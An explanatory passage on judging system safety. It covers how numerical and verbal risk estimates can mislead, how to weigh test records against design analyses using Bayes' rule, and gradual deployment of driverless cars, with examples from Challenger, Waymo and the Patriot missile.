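Both numbers and words can mislead when people use them to describe risk. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

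Some figures can be based on facts. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. This is harder for a new kind of AI because there are few similar systems to count.

Even rough figures can show which judgement matters most. An engineer who distrusts every figure in the valve example still has good reason to examine the sensor before running more trials in ordinary weather. But the figures are too rough to justify telling the public that the risk is exactly 5.5 per cent.

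### When the evidence conflicts

Under Bayes' rule, a result that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false should not change confidence in the claim. This helps decide which evidence should prevail when a test record and a design analysis conflict.

If a failure happens that the analysis had ruled out, engineers should trust the observation over the analysis. They should check that the test oracle was correct, but if the failure was real, the claim that it was impossible is false, however many earlier trials were clean. They also need to find the false assumption in the analysis, because other conclusions may depend on it. For the same reason, Waymo's renewed freeway incursions are stronger evidence about its repair than an explanation of why the repair should have worked.

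A large and recent record should also outweigh a general worry about the design if the record comes from conditions that match those the system will face. For example, nobody can fully explain how the neural networks in a driverless car work. But if Waymo's cars were dangerous on the streets where they operate, they would very probably have injured more people there than they have.

Design evidence should override test results if it identifies a specific way to fail that the tests could not have triggered, such as the Patriot's clock error, which short trials would have missed. The assessment also has to rely mainly on design evidence if the claimed failure rate is too low to confirm by testing, or if an opponent can look for conditions that the testers never tried.

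When neither tests nor a design argument covers a condition, the cautious choice is to keep the system out of that condition, or to begin with so little use that a failure would do limited harm. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Peter Bishop and colleagues on releasing driverless cars gradually. A company starts with a small amount of driving, and each period of safe operation supports a cautious prediction about the next, somewhat larger one.
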